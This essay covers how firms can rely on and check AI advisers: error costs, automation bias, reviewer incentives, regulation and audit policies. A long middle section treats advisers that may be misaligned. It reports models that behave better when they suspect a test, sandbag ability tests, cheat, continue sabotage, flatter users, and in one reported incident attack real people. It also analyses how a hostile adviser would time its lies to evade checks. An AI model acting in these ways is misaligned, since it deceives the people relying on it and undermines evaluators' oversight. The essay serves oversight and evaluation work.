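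Rare errors are harder to notice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and concludes that very accurate output can take more work to verify than less accurate output. In the puzzle, physician and mammogram experiments, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong. The firm's reviewer would see only one wrong answer in 20, and so may catch a smaller share of the errors than the table shows.

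When errors are rare, reviewers also have less reason to look for them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to keep them working grows without limit as the adviser's error rate approaches zero. Suppose that a careful reading takes effort that the firm's reviewer values at $50 and catches 70% of wrong answers, while a careless one catches none. With adviser A, careful reading makes the final answer right 3.5 percentage points more often, so a bonus for each right answer would have to be about $1,430 to make the effort worthwhile, or $1.4m a year. If the adviser were wrong on only 1% of questions, the bonuses would come to $7.1m a year.

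Fluent answers also look right. A 2021 study reported in Communications of the ACM found that adding explanations to an AI's answers could make people more likely to accept the answers, whether or not they were correct. Reviewers can check an explanation, but many people take its presence as a sign that the answer is sound.

Finally, what people believe about an adviser affects how they judge each of its answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, among people who consulted the chatbot, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI more than tripled the odds of following its wrong answer. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one.

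### When a better adviser lowers the catch rate

If trust weakens checking, people may check a more accurate adviser less carefully. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Some received recommendations from an AI whose quality was assigned at random. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés and, as Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute puts it, were less likely to "fall asleep" and automatically select the recommended candidate.

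The same thing could happen in the running case if the firm moved from A to B. With A, 15 errors a year get through the check. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rates reads B's answers less closely, and 15 still get through. The catch rate is then

s = 1 − 1.5%/p,

where p is the adviser's error rate. For B, with an error rate of 4%, this gives 62.5%. If the reviewer believes that B is wrong half as often as it really is, the model predicts that twice as many errors will get through.

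| How the reviewer treats B's answers | Catch rate | Errors acted on | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads them as closely as A's | 70% | 12 | $3.02m |
| Reads less, knowing B's true error rate | 62.5% | 15 | $3.62m |
| Reads less, believing B errs half as often as it does | 25% | 30 | $6.61m |

Checking A's answers cost $3.63m. The better adviser therefore saves the firm almost nothing in the second row and leaves it about $3m a year worse off in the third. Quicker reading would recover less than $0.4m of that loss. The formula also implies that this reviewer would stop reading altogether once an adviser's error rate fell to 1.5%.

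Trusting an adviser too much does more damage than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the adviser is ten times as accurate as it is saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less accurate than it is loses 7 minutes. A firm that is unsure how accurate a new adviser is should therefore give its reviewers a pessimistic estimate.

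### What raises the catch rate

Pay and immediate feedback made people much better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. Half of them received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they weren't just more suspicious. In the running case, a 22.3-point rise in the catch rate would be worth about $2.2m a year. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and a firm seldom learns straight away whether a contract clause was sound.

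The firm can get some of that feedback from seeded errors, which are wrong answers it plants among the real ones and already knows how to correct. Yin and colleagues show that a bonus for catching them keeps reviewers working however accurate the adviser becomes. If one in 20 of the answers a reviewer sees is seeded, a bonus of about $1,430 per catch gives the reviewer the same incentive as the scheme above but costs about $53,000 a year instead of $1.4m.

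Seeding also measures the catch rate. A reviewer who finds 37 of 53 seeded errors has a catch rate of about 70%, give or take 12 points. The seeded errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them, and the firm has to remove them before anyone acts on them. Mistakes that staff have already corrected work well as seeded errors. Yin and colleagues derive their result from a model of reviewers who weigh pay against effort, so it doesn't estimate how much seeding would raise real reviewers' catch rate.

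Accountability also seems to help. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) cites experiments from 2000 in which people who were accountable for their accuracy checked an automated aid more often and made fewer errors.

Sources that people can open have a smaller effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and an AI's answers. Each answer came with an explanation, links to real sources, both, or neither.

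| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Sources | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |

Without sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone raised the share of wrong answers that people caught by ten percentage points, but adding an explanation removed most of that gain. Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves, as people then accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

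Sources might help more if more people opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to open sources, so opening them may not account for the whole difference.

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment at Harvard by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, with 200 online workers and a simulated AI. The researchers tested "cognitive forcing functions", which slow the user down. One version had people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. When the researchers made the AI give wrong advice, the forcing functions improved performance more than explanations did. Participants disliked them, and people who already tended to enjoy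 hard thinking gained the most.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives a rough idea of how much reviewers could gain by answering before they see the AI's answer. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had access to it solved 31.5% of the puzzles, 14 percentage points fewer than people working alone. A reviewer who answers first starts with the same chance of being right as someone working alone, and can look harder whenever the two answers differ. But answering first takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so the firm could do this only for its riskiest questions.

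Other remedies have made little difference:

- *A clearer display.* *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.
- *A second option.* In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was not statistically significant.
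- *Asking experts whether they agree.* In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They agreed less with planted errors than with correct ratings, but changed their own rating only 21% of the time after a planted error, hardly more than the 17% after a correct one.

In the second of these results, people who saw a wrong answer from the model adopted it more often than not. A firm that refers A's least confident answers to a specialist should therefore have the specialist work on the question before seeing A's answer.

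### What regulators expect of the reviewer

US law on medical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis of the recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. Another rules out software that analyses medical images. Software that fails any condition counts as a device, and its maker may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

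In explaining how it applies these conditions, the FDA warned in 2022 that clinicians making urgent decisions are especially prone to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, because they have little time to consider anything else. In revised guidance from January 2026, the FDA became more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if the other conditions are met.

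US law therefore lets a clinician's review replace a regulator's review of the product. That makes sense if clinicians who can check the basis of a recommendation usually do so. The trial in Pakistan gives reason to doubt that they do, because those physicians had time, training and other reference material, and the wrong advice still made their diagnoses worse.

The EU's AI Act requires both kinds of protection for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess it against requirements that include accuracy and robustness. The provider must also design it so that people can oversee it, remain aware of automation bias, and override its output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems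 that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Anyone who sells or uses a high-risk system should confirm which date applies. Ordinary business advice on contracts or tax is not on the high-risk list, so a firm like the one in the running case can mostly decide for itself how much to check.

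### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have been stricter with lawyers. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them.

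Some later penalties have been heavier. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed special master in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. The special master at first found the cited decisions persuasive, then tried to look them up and discovered that some did not exist. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. The judge reasoned that fines did not seem to be deterring others.

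The High Court in London took a similar view in June 2025 of a solicitor whose client had done the legal research with AI. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court held that the solicitor should have checked the client's work. It referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator and warned that lawyers who file invented cases may face contempt proceedings.

These decisions show that some lawyers skip even a one-minute check that would almost certainly expose an invented case. Detecting that a real case does not support the argument takes much longer, because someone has to read it. The decisions cannot show how often lawyers catch invented cases, because judges never see the ones that lawyers remove before filing.

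## Advice from a model that may be trying to mislead

The catch rates in the running case are based on honest mistakes. An adviser with aims of its own could choose when to give wrong advice, and would do best to choose questions where an error is very harmful and hard to find. A firm that thinks this is possible has to decide how far to follow the advice, if at all.

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) works out the most cautious way to use such an adviser. With known probability α (the alignment probability), the adviser truthfully reports what it knows. Otherwise it is misaligned and may say anything. The user doesn't know what a misaligned adviser wants, so the user assumes it will pick its reports to do as much damage as possible, and chooses the rule for responding to reports that has the highest average payoff under that assumption.

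### Why extreme reports deserve less trust

Suppose a firm asks the adviser for its chance of losing a legal dispute and sets money aside in proportion to the answer. If it sets aside too much or too little, its loss grows with the square of the gap. An honest adviser's estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

The best cautious rule has a trust region, a range of reports that the firm takes at face value. The firm treats a report outside this range as if the adviser had reported the nearest edge. In this example, Dworczak and Smolin's equations give the following ranges.

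| Alignment probability | Trust region | How the firm treats a report of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | none | as 50%, its own starting estimate |
| 60% | 45–55% | as 55% |
| 80% | 33–67% | as 67% |
| 90% | 24–76% | as 76% |
| 99% | 8–92% | as 92% |

The edges depend on who sends the extreme reports. A hostile adviser does most damage by reporting a high chance when the true chance is below 50%, and a low chance when it is above. With an alignment probability of 90%, honest advisers report more than 76% in about 215 of 1,000 disputes, and the true chance of losing those disputes averages 88%. Hostile advisers report more than 76% in another 50, where the true chance averages 25%. The average over all 265 disputes is 76%, so the firm is right to act on 76% whether the report was 80% or 99%.

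A report of 60% can only come from an honest adviser, because a hostile one would do more harm with an extreme lie. A wider trust region would help the firm more if the adviser is honest but expose it to bigger lies if the adviser is hostile.

In other problems, the nearest edge is the one where the user loses the least expected payoff if the original report was true. Mathematicians call this loss a Bregman distance, and in the example it is the squared gap. The region is also skewed towards beliefs at which new information changes the decision less. If setting aside too little for a lost dispute did more harm than setting aside too much for a won one, the whole range would move up.

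The user doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, when the number of possible reports is finite, the rule is also the best reply to the most damaging strategy a hostile adviser could adopt. Knowing that strategy beforehand would therefore not raise the guaranteed payoff. They suggest applying the rule in radiology, where doctors would use a model's moderate estimates of the chance of cancer as reported, but would treat a near-certain estimate as strong evidence that still needs a further test or a second reader.

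### When an unreliable adviser is still worth hearing

With only two possible states, such as winning or losing, an adviser is useless unless α exceeds one half. When α is exactly one half, a hostile adviser can cancel out the honest reports by always reporting the opposite of the truth.

Lying is harder when there are more possible states. Suppose that ten tax codes are equally likely to apply and the adviser knows the right one. To make the reports worthless, a hostile adviser would have to make every code come up equally often, whatever the truth. It can't do this once α exceeds 10%, because the honest reports alone name the right code more than 10% of the time. With α at 20%, the reported code is right at least 20% of the time, twice as often as a random guess.

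Dworczak and Smolin show that, with N possible states, the threshold at which an adviser can become useful lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows. In one of their examples, it stays at 1/2 however many states there are. An adviser who barely beats a guess is useful only if the user can adjust the decision slightly in response, but many high-stakes decisions are yes or no.

### Accepting or declining a project

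When the user has only two options and no information besides the advice, Dworczak and Smolin find that the best rule is almost always all or nothing. The user should either follow every recommendation or ignore them all. Let G be the average gain from acting when honest advice favours it, and L the average loss from acting when honest advice opposes it, both averaged over all cases. The user should follow the adviser if α exceeds

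max(L, G) / (L + G).

This is never below one half, and it rises as losses and gains become more unequal.

Suppose a project is good or bad with equal chance, and the adviser knows which. Accepting a good project gains 1, accepting a bad one loses C, and declining gives 0. If C is greater than 1, a firm without an adviser should decline every project. An honest adviser recommends only the good half, which is worth 1/2 per project on average. A hostile one recommends only the bad half, at an average loss of C/2. Following the adviser therefore pays if

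α · 1/2 > (1 − α) · C/2, or α > C/(1 + C).

When C = 4, the firm needs an alignment probability above 80%. When the firm in the running case could call an expert, a wrong answer's loss was 24 times a right answer's gain. With C = 24, the firm needs a probability above 96%.

A check lowers this threshold. Suppose the firm examines every project the adviser recommends, catching 70% of the bad ones and wrongly rejecting 10% of the good ones, and declines whatever fails. Honest advice is now worth 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 per project, and hostile advice loses 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.6. Following the adviser pays if

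α > 0.6 / (0.45 + 0.6) = 0.57.

With C = 24, the same check lowers the threshold only from 96% to 89%.

Checking can also leave the firm worse off, even if it is free. When C = 4 and α is above about 97%, the firm loses more from the good projects the check wrongly rejects than it gains from the sabotage the check stops. But that calculation leaves out honest errors, which would still give the firm a reason to check.

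### Checks against deliberate errors

The 70% catch rate may not hold against a hostile adviser, which can learn or guess what the check looks for. Carlsmith's manager, who catches innocent bugs but misses hidden ones, has this problem. The next table shows the alignment probability the firm needs when C = 4 and the check still rejects 10% of good projects.

| Catch rate on deliberate errors | Alignment probability needed |
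|---|---|
| 70% | 57% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 0% | 82% |

If the check flags bad projects no more often than good ones, it doesn't lower the threshold, and a check that misses every deliberate error is worse than no check. A firm that puts α at 70% and trusts the check's measured catch rate would expect to gain 0.135 per project. If the check catches only 30% of deliberate errors, the firm loses 0.105 per project instead.

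Seeded errors based on old mistakes can't reveal this weakness, so the firm could ask a specialist or another model to write wrong recommendations designed to get past the reviewer, and count how many the reviewer catches. The result would still overstate the reviewer's reliability if the adviser is better at deception than whoever wrote the test cases.

### Where an alignment probability could come from

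Dworczak and Smolin take α as given, so a firm has to get its estimate from another source. α is a judgement about the adviser as a whole, and is easily confused with an error rate. An adviser that makes honest mistakes on 10% of questions will spread them over the year. If the adviser instead has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the firm probably has no problem, but the adviser may be misleading it on any question the adviser chooses.

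A hostile adviser that lied at every opportunity would soon be caught, so one that planned ahead would save its lies for the largest decisions. A clean record is therefore limited evidence that an adviser can be trusted. Suppose a firm puts α, the probability that its adviser isn't hostile, at 90% and then grades 100 answers without finding a lie. If a hostile adviser would have lied on 5% of them, Bayes' rule raises α to 99.9%. If it would have lied once in 1,000 questions, α rises only to 90.9%. If it lies only when nobody is grading, α stays at 90%.

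Developers and outside institutes can look for misalignment more directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that place models in simulated work scenarios to see whether they pursue the goals their users intended. It also examines whether the models can tell these scenarios from real use. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, argues that examining behaviour alone won't be enough. In May 2026 it called for outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activity, because a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down (Apollo Research, 2026).

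### Models that suspect a test

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses its title term for a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it, and describes two ways this can distort the results. A model may underperform on purpose to seem less capable, or it may appear safer and more cooperative than it is. The second is the main concern for someone estimating the probability that a model is aligned.

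Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December summary of its testing, warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 usually considered that it might be in an alignment test. The technical report behind the summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties weakened faster than the institute had expected.

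In 43% of audit conversations, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This is the main figure in Anthropic's November 2026 report on the model, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), and it comes from readouts of the model's internal activity. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects every test but behaves the same in real use would still have a reliable record, and Anthropic asks its models to behave the same whether or not they are being tested.

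Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. If a buyer's test looked like that benchmark to Fable, it would understate Fable's cheating almost fivefold. But peralice calls the result tentative, and chose that line because it seemed the most likely to have an effect. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

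In a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it.

*Trilemma* (2026) found that AI agents that suspected they were being tested deceived others about as often as those that didn't. The agents acted for fictional employees and had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. The experiment had only 41 relevant cases of suspicion, so it rules out a large difference but not a modest one. Most of the suspicion came from two DeepSeek models, so other models may react differently.

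Models newer than Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved better than it did in safety tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI, which both run such tests, disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. A buyer would raise α if better training explained the improvement, but not if awareness of being tested did.

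Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a security exercise in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation and found that the model often concluded, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

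### Tests that look like real work

If a model always knows when someone is testing it, tests can't reveal its aims, because a misaligned model will behave well in every test and pursue its own aims afterwards. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies the case where the model can't tell. The tester gives the model N tests that look exactly like the real task, erases its memory after each one, and puts it to real use only if it behaves well in all of them.

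A misaligned model then faces a dilemma. If it always behaves well, it gets into real use but never does what it wants there. If it always misbehaves, it fails the first test. Let R be how much it values misbehaving in real use, relative to its dislike of behaving well there, and p its chance of behaving well each time. It chooses p to maximise

pᴺ × [(1 − p)·R − p], which gives p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

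The model therefore misbehaves some of the time, and each extra test is another chance to catch it. The table uses R = 3 and a firm that initially gives the model a 70% chance of being aligned, which is too low for the firm to follow unchecked advice in the project example.

| Disguised tests | Chance that a misaligned model passes them all | Alignment probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 86% |
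| 5 | 9.5% | 96% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 99% |

One convincing test would raise α from 70% to above the 80% the firm needs, but α would stay at 70% however many tests the firm ran if the model recognised them as tests.

Uncertainty can also improve the behaviour of a misaligned model that passes the test. With R = 9, the tester can set the pass mark so that the model behaves well up to 90% of the time, both in tests and in real use. If a right answer gains the firm 1 and a wrong one loses it 4, even this model would be worth using at the 90% rate, with an average gain of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. But the tester must commit to the rule beforehand. Otherwise the model has less incentive to behave well, because a firm that profits from using it can be expected to use it anyway.

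A tester who can't erase the model's memory could vary the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this also works with commitment. Without commitment, they show that the tests achieve nothing, because a model that reaches the last possible round can infer that the task is real.

Few tests imitate real use perfectly. Chen and colleagues prove that their method still exposes misaligned models when there are clues about whether a model is being tested, provided that every clue it might see in real use also appears regularly in tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers a model that sometimes sees proof that its work is real. Such a model may behave well until the proof appears, in which case the tests are uninformative, however many are run. When the proof is absent, the model can also infer that a test is more likely.

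*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) argues that convincing simulations should be possible in practice under some conditions. It helps that a firm can use questions from its own files and that a new chat session normally starts without memory of earlier ones. But an old question may contain a deadline that has passed or a law that has since changed, and a model that can search the web might find the outcome. The firm could instead ask the adviser about live cases, where there is no artificial setting to detect, and have the specialist answer some of them independently.

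*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers tests of ability, in which a model can pretend to be less capable than it is but not more capable. If more capable models are also better aligned, a tester can give more freedom to models that prove their ability, because the worse-aligned ones can't fake it. If more capable models are worse aligned, they can hide by underperforming, so the tester can do no better than set the same limits for every model.

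Users can also limit a model instead of testing it. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), Fudenberg and Liang again assume that the probability of alignment is known and that a misaligned model is hostile, but they ask what information to show the model and which decisions to leave to it. A misaligned model that wants to avoid detection has to keep its reports consistent with what the user already knows. For example, a bank that knows roughly how many applicants in each group repay their loans would notice if a model rejected nearly all applicants. The model could still pick the wrong applicants within a group, so hiding the details it would need to do this may reduce the harm.

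### Whether the worst case is too cautious

Few advisers are likely to be as hostile as the one in *Robust Trust*. In its published tests, UK AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted, though it adds that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates such findings. When the testers placed models partway through an act of sabotage, Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7, also from Anthropic, never did.

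Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a more common fault, and training that rewards approval encourages it. In the project example, a sycophantic adviser might recommend every project because the client hopes to go ahead. The following table compares this adviser with a hostile one and one that recommends projects at random, with C = 4 and the original check.

| What a misaligned adviser does | Alignment needed without the check | Alignment needed with the check |
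|---|---|---|
| Recommends only bad projects | 80% | 57% |
| Recommends every project | 75% | 25% |
| Recommends half the projects at random | 60% | 14% |

Without a check, a firm needs hardly more confidence in its adviser when planning for sabotage than when planning for flattery. A flattering adviser approves everything, so it lets through every bad project, and the good projects it approves offset only a quarter of the loss. With a check, the difference is large, because the check stops most of the bad projects and lets most of the good ones through. A firm that worries only about flattery could therefore use a checked adviser it has little confidence in, as long as the flattery doesn't also sway the person doing the checking.

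An adviser's motives can also fall between honesty and sabotage. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that earns a small payment whenever the user relies on it, right or wrong. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and only the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard. It isn't trying to do harm, but it has an incentive to sound confident on hard tasks, although if it fails in the first round, it may lose the user's trust in the second. An AI vendor that charges per answer has a similar incentive.

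*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that requiring near-certain alignment makes sense for someone who would trust an AI with any problem, but not for someone deciding whether to trust it with a particular task. That user should weigh the chance that the AI's goals differ from their own against its greater accuracy and the abilities it has that they lack. A slightly misaligned adviser that knows far more than the user may still be the better choice. Planning for the worst case remains sensible where one bad decision could be ruinous.

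The difficulty of estimating α is harder to avoid. Two careful people could read the same test results and estimate it at 65% and 95%, and the evidence described above would not prove either wrong. In the project example, they would disagree about whether to follow unchecked advice, which requires an α above 80%. If the check still catches 70% of errors when they are deliberate, the threshold for advice that has passed it is 57%, and both would follow that advice. If it catches only 30% of deliberate errors, the threshold is 76% and they disagree again.

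## Using both methods together

A firm can choose an adviser by its record and still check its answers. The checks then reveal errors that help the firm decide whether to keep the adviser. For the firm in the running case, the work comes in this order:

1. **Price the errors.** For each kind of question, estimate what a wrong answer would cost if someone acted on it, and what a check and a replacement cost.
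2. **Drop advisers that fail a minimum standard.** The specialist's time sets one limit. If an adviser is wrong on more than about 17% of questions, the check will reject more than 200 answers a year, which is more than the specialist can replace. Another limit might exclude any model that gives a ruinous answer in tests on the most dangerous kind of question.
3. **Choose among the rest.** Compare them on the same questions from the firm's own files, and count the errors that remain after the check.
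4. **Set a threshold for doubt.** Use graded answers to find the confidence score below which errors become common.
5. **Decide which answers to check.** This depends on the cost of an error and on how often each group of answers is wrong.
6. **Audit a random sample of the others.** Otherwise nobody will notice if the confident answers get worse.
7. **Review the choice of adviser.** Do this at fixed intervals and whenever a version changes, and keep testing advisers the firm has dropped, as pension plans should do with fired fund managers.

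### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming's inspection rule shows how the cost of errors determines which answers to check. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets it out for a factory that buys parts, a fraction p of them defective. Inspecting a part costs k₁, and repairing a product that contains a defective part costs k₂. A defective part needs replacing whether the factory finds it early or late, so the cost of the new part cancels out. Inspection saves p·k₂ per part on average and costs k₁, so it pays if

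p > k₁/k₂.

When every part has the same p, the factory should therefore inspect all of them or none.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit at 30 cents each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the tests wasted almost $18 on each set of 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking saved money if more than 0.05% of transactions had mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

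The rule assumes only one kind of part, available replacements, and a final test that fails every product with a defective part and passes all others. It also assumes a stable process, so even a factory that has stopped inspecting must sample enough parts to confirm that the supplier's defect rate has not changed.

Most of these assumptions don't hold for AI advice. Questions differ in difficulty and in how much harm an error would do, so the firm can group similar questions and apply the rule to each group separately. There is often no final test, so C has to include the harm from errors that nobody finds in time. The check also misses some errors and rejects some right answers.

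### Checking the doubtful answers first

A's 200 least confident answers are wrong 17% of the time and the other 800 only 2% of the time. Suppose the firm uses the same check on both groups, with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. For the doubtful group, the check pays if

0.17 × 0.7 × C > $500 + $1,000 × (0.83 × 0.1 + 0.17 × 0.7),

which means that C must exceed about $5,900. For the confident group, the same calculation gives about $43,700. The next table compares the yearly totals at three prices.

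| Cost of an error | Check nothing | Check the 200 doubtful answers | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | **$0.15m** | $0.22m | $0.68m |
| $20,000 | $1.00m | **$0.66m** | $0.93m |
| $200,000 | $10.0m | $5.38m | **$3.63m** |

At $20,000, checking all its answers would save a firm $70,000 a year, while checking just the doubtful group would save almost five times as much. At $200,000, both groups are worth checking.

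False alarms explain much of the difference. In the doubtful group, about three in five rejected answers are wrong, compared with one in eight in the confident group. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, similarly finds that checks by language models are worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where people later filter out the false alarms.

The check may also catch a smaller share of confident errors, because they tend to look right. If each error costs $200,000, checking the confident group still saves money as long as the check catches more than about 15% of its errors. People in the experiments described earlier caught about 20% to 60%.

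When there isn't enough time for every worthwhile check, the most doubtful answers shouldn't always come first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

(chance of error × harm × chance that a review can fix it) / cost of the review.

Suppose one answer has a 20% chance of containing a $50,000 error and another has a 3% chance of containing a $2m error. If reviews cost the same and are equally likely to fix either error, the second answer should be reviewed first, because its expected loss is $60,000, compared with $10,000 for the first.

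Park and colleagues tested this idea on 720 answers, half of them with planted errors, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking answers by risk alone and ranking them by the new score each found about 140 wrong answers. The available evidence could correct only 43 of those found by risk alone, compared with 102 of those found by the new score. However, the new score left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because the researchers had made those harder to fix. A firm that can discard a bad answer and ask a specialist also benefits from finding errors that its reviewers can't fix, so it should give less weight to how easily a reviewer can correct an error.

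### Accept, check or refer

Some answers are so doubtful that checking them wastes money. The totals above assume that a replacement costs $1,000 and is always right. The expert in the earlier referral example charges $2,000 and is wrong 3% of the time, so each replacement really costs $8,000. If q is the chance that an answer is wrong, the firm can choose between three average costs:

- accepting it unchecked costs $200,000·q
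- checking it, and replacing it if it fails, costs $1,300 + $64,800·q
- sending the question straight to the expert costs $8,000.

Accepting is cheapest when q is below about 1%, checking is cheapest from there to about 10%, and referral is cheapest above that.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when a quick score is calibrated, the best policy accepts high-scoring answers, rejects low-scoring ones and runs a thorough check on those in between. On Sudoku puzzles, running the thorough check on every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.32 thorough checks per puzzle, while the selective policy solved 43.1% with 2.87. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the quick score was less decisive, the selective policy got 60% right with two thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when every step was checked.

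On the curve invented earlier for adviser A, the 600 most confident answers are wrong 0.8% of the time, so the firm would accept them. It would check the next 200 and refer the last 200, but that takes about 227 answers from the expert, who has time for 200. If the firm instead refers only the 100 least confident questions and checks the other 300, the yearly total is $3.75m, compared with $4.54m for checking everything with the same expert. Referring only 100 also leaves the expert time for about 55 audits.

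The weak point is the 600 unchecked answers. The graded sample contained only five errors, so the true error rate of these answers could be as high as 2.2%. At that rate, checking them would save about $1m a year. A cautious firm would keep checking them until it has graded more answers.

### Choosing the checker

A model that answers well may be a poor checker. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) tested two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed a third model's draft answers, 786 of which were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 errors but made 122 right answers wrong, which left 762 right, fewer than with no review. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 errors and made 66 right answers wrong, which left 813 right. The two models' own accuracy would not have shown which was the better reviewer.

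A firm with several possible checks therefore needs to know how often each passes right answers, how often it passes wrong ones, and what it costs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, call these figures the check's "price". They measure each check's price on a small graded set and use it to decide which checks to run and when to stop. On mathematics questions, the resulting system gave 76.1% of its answers and withheld the rest. Fewer than 1.5% of the answers it gave were wrong.

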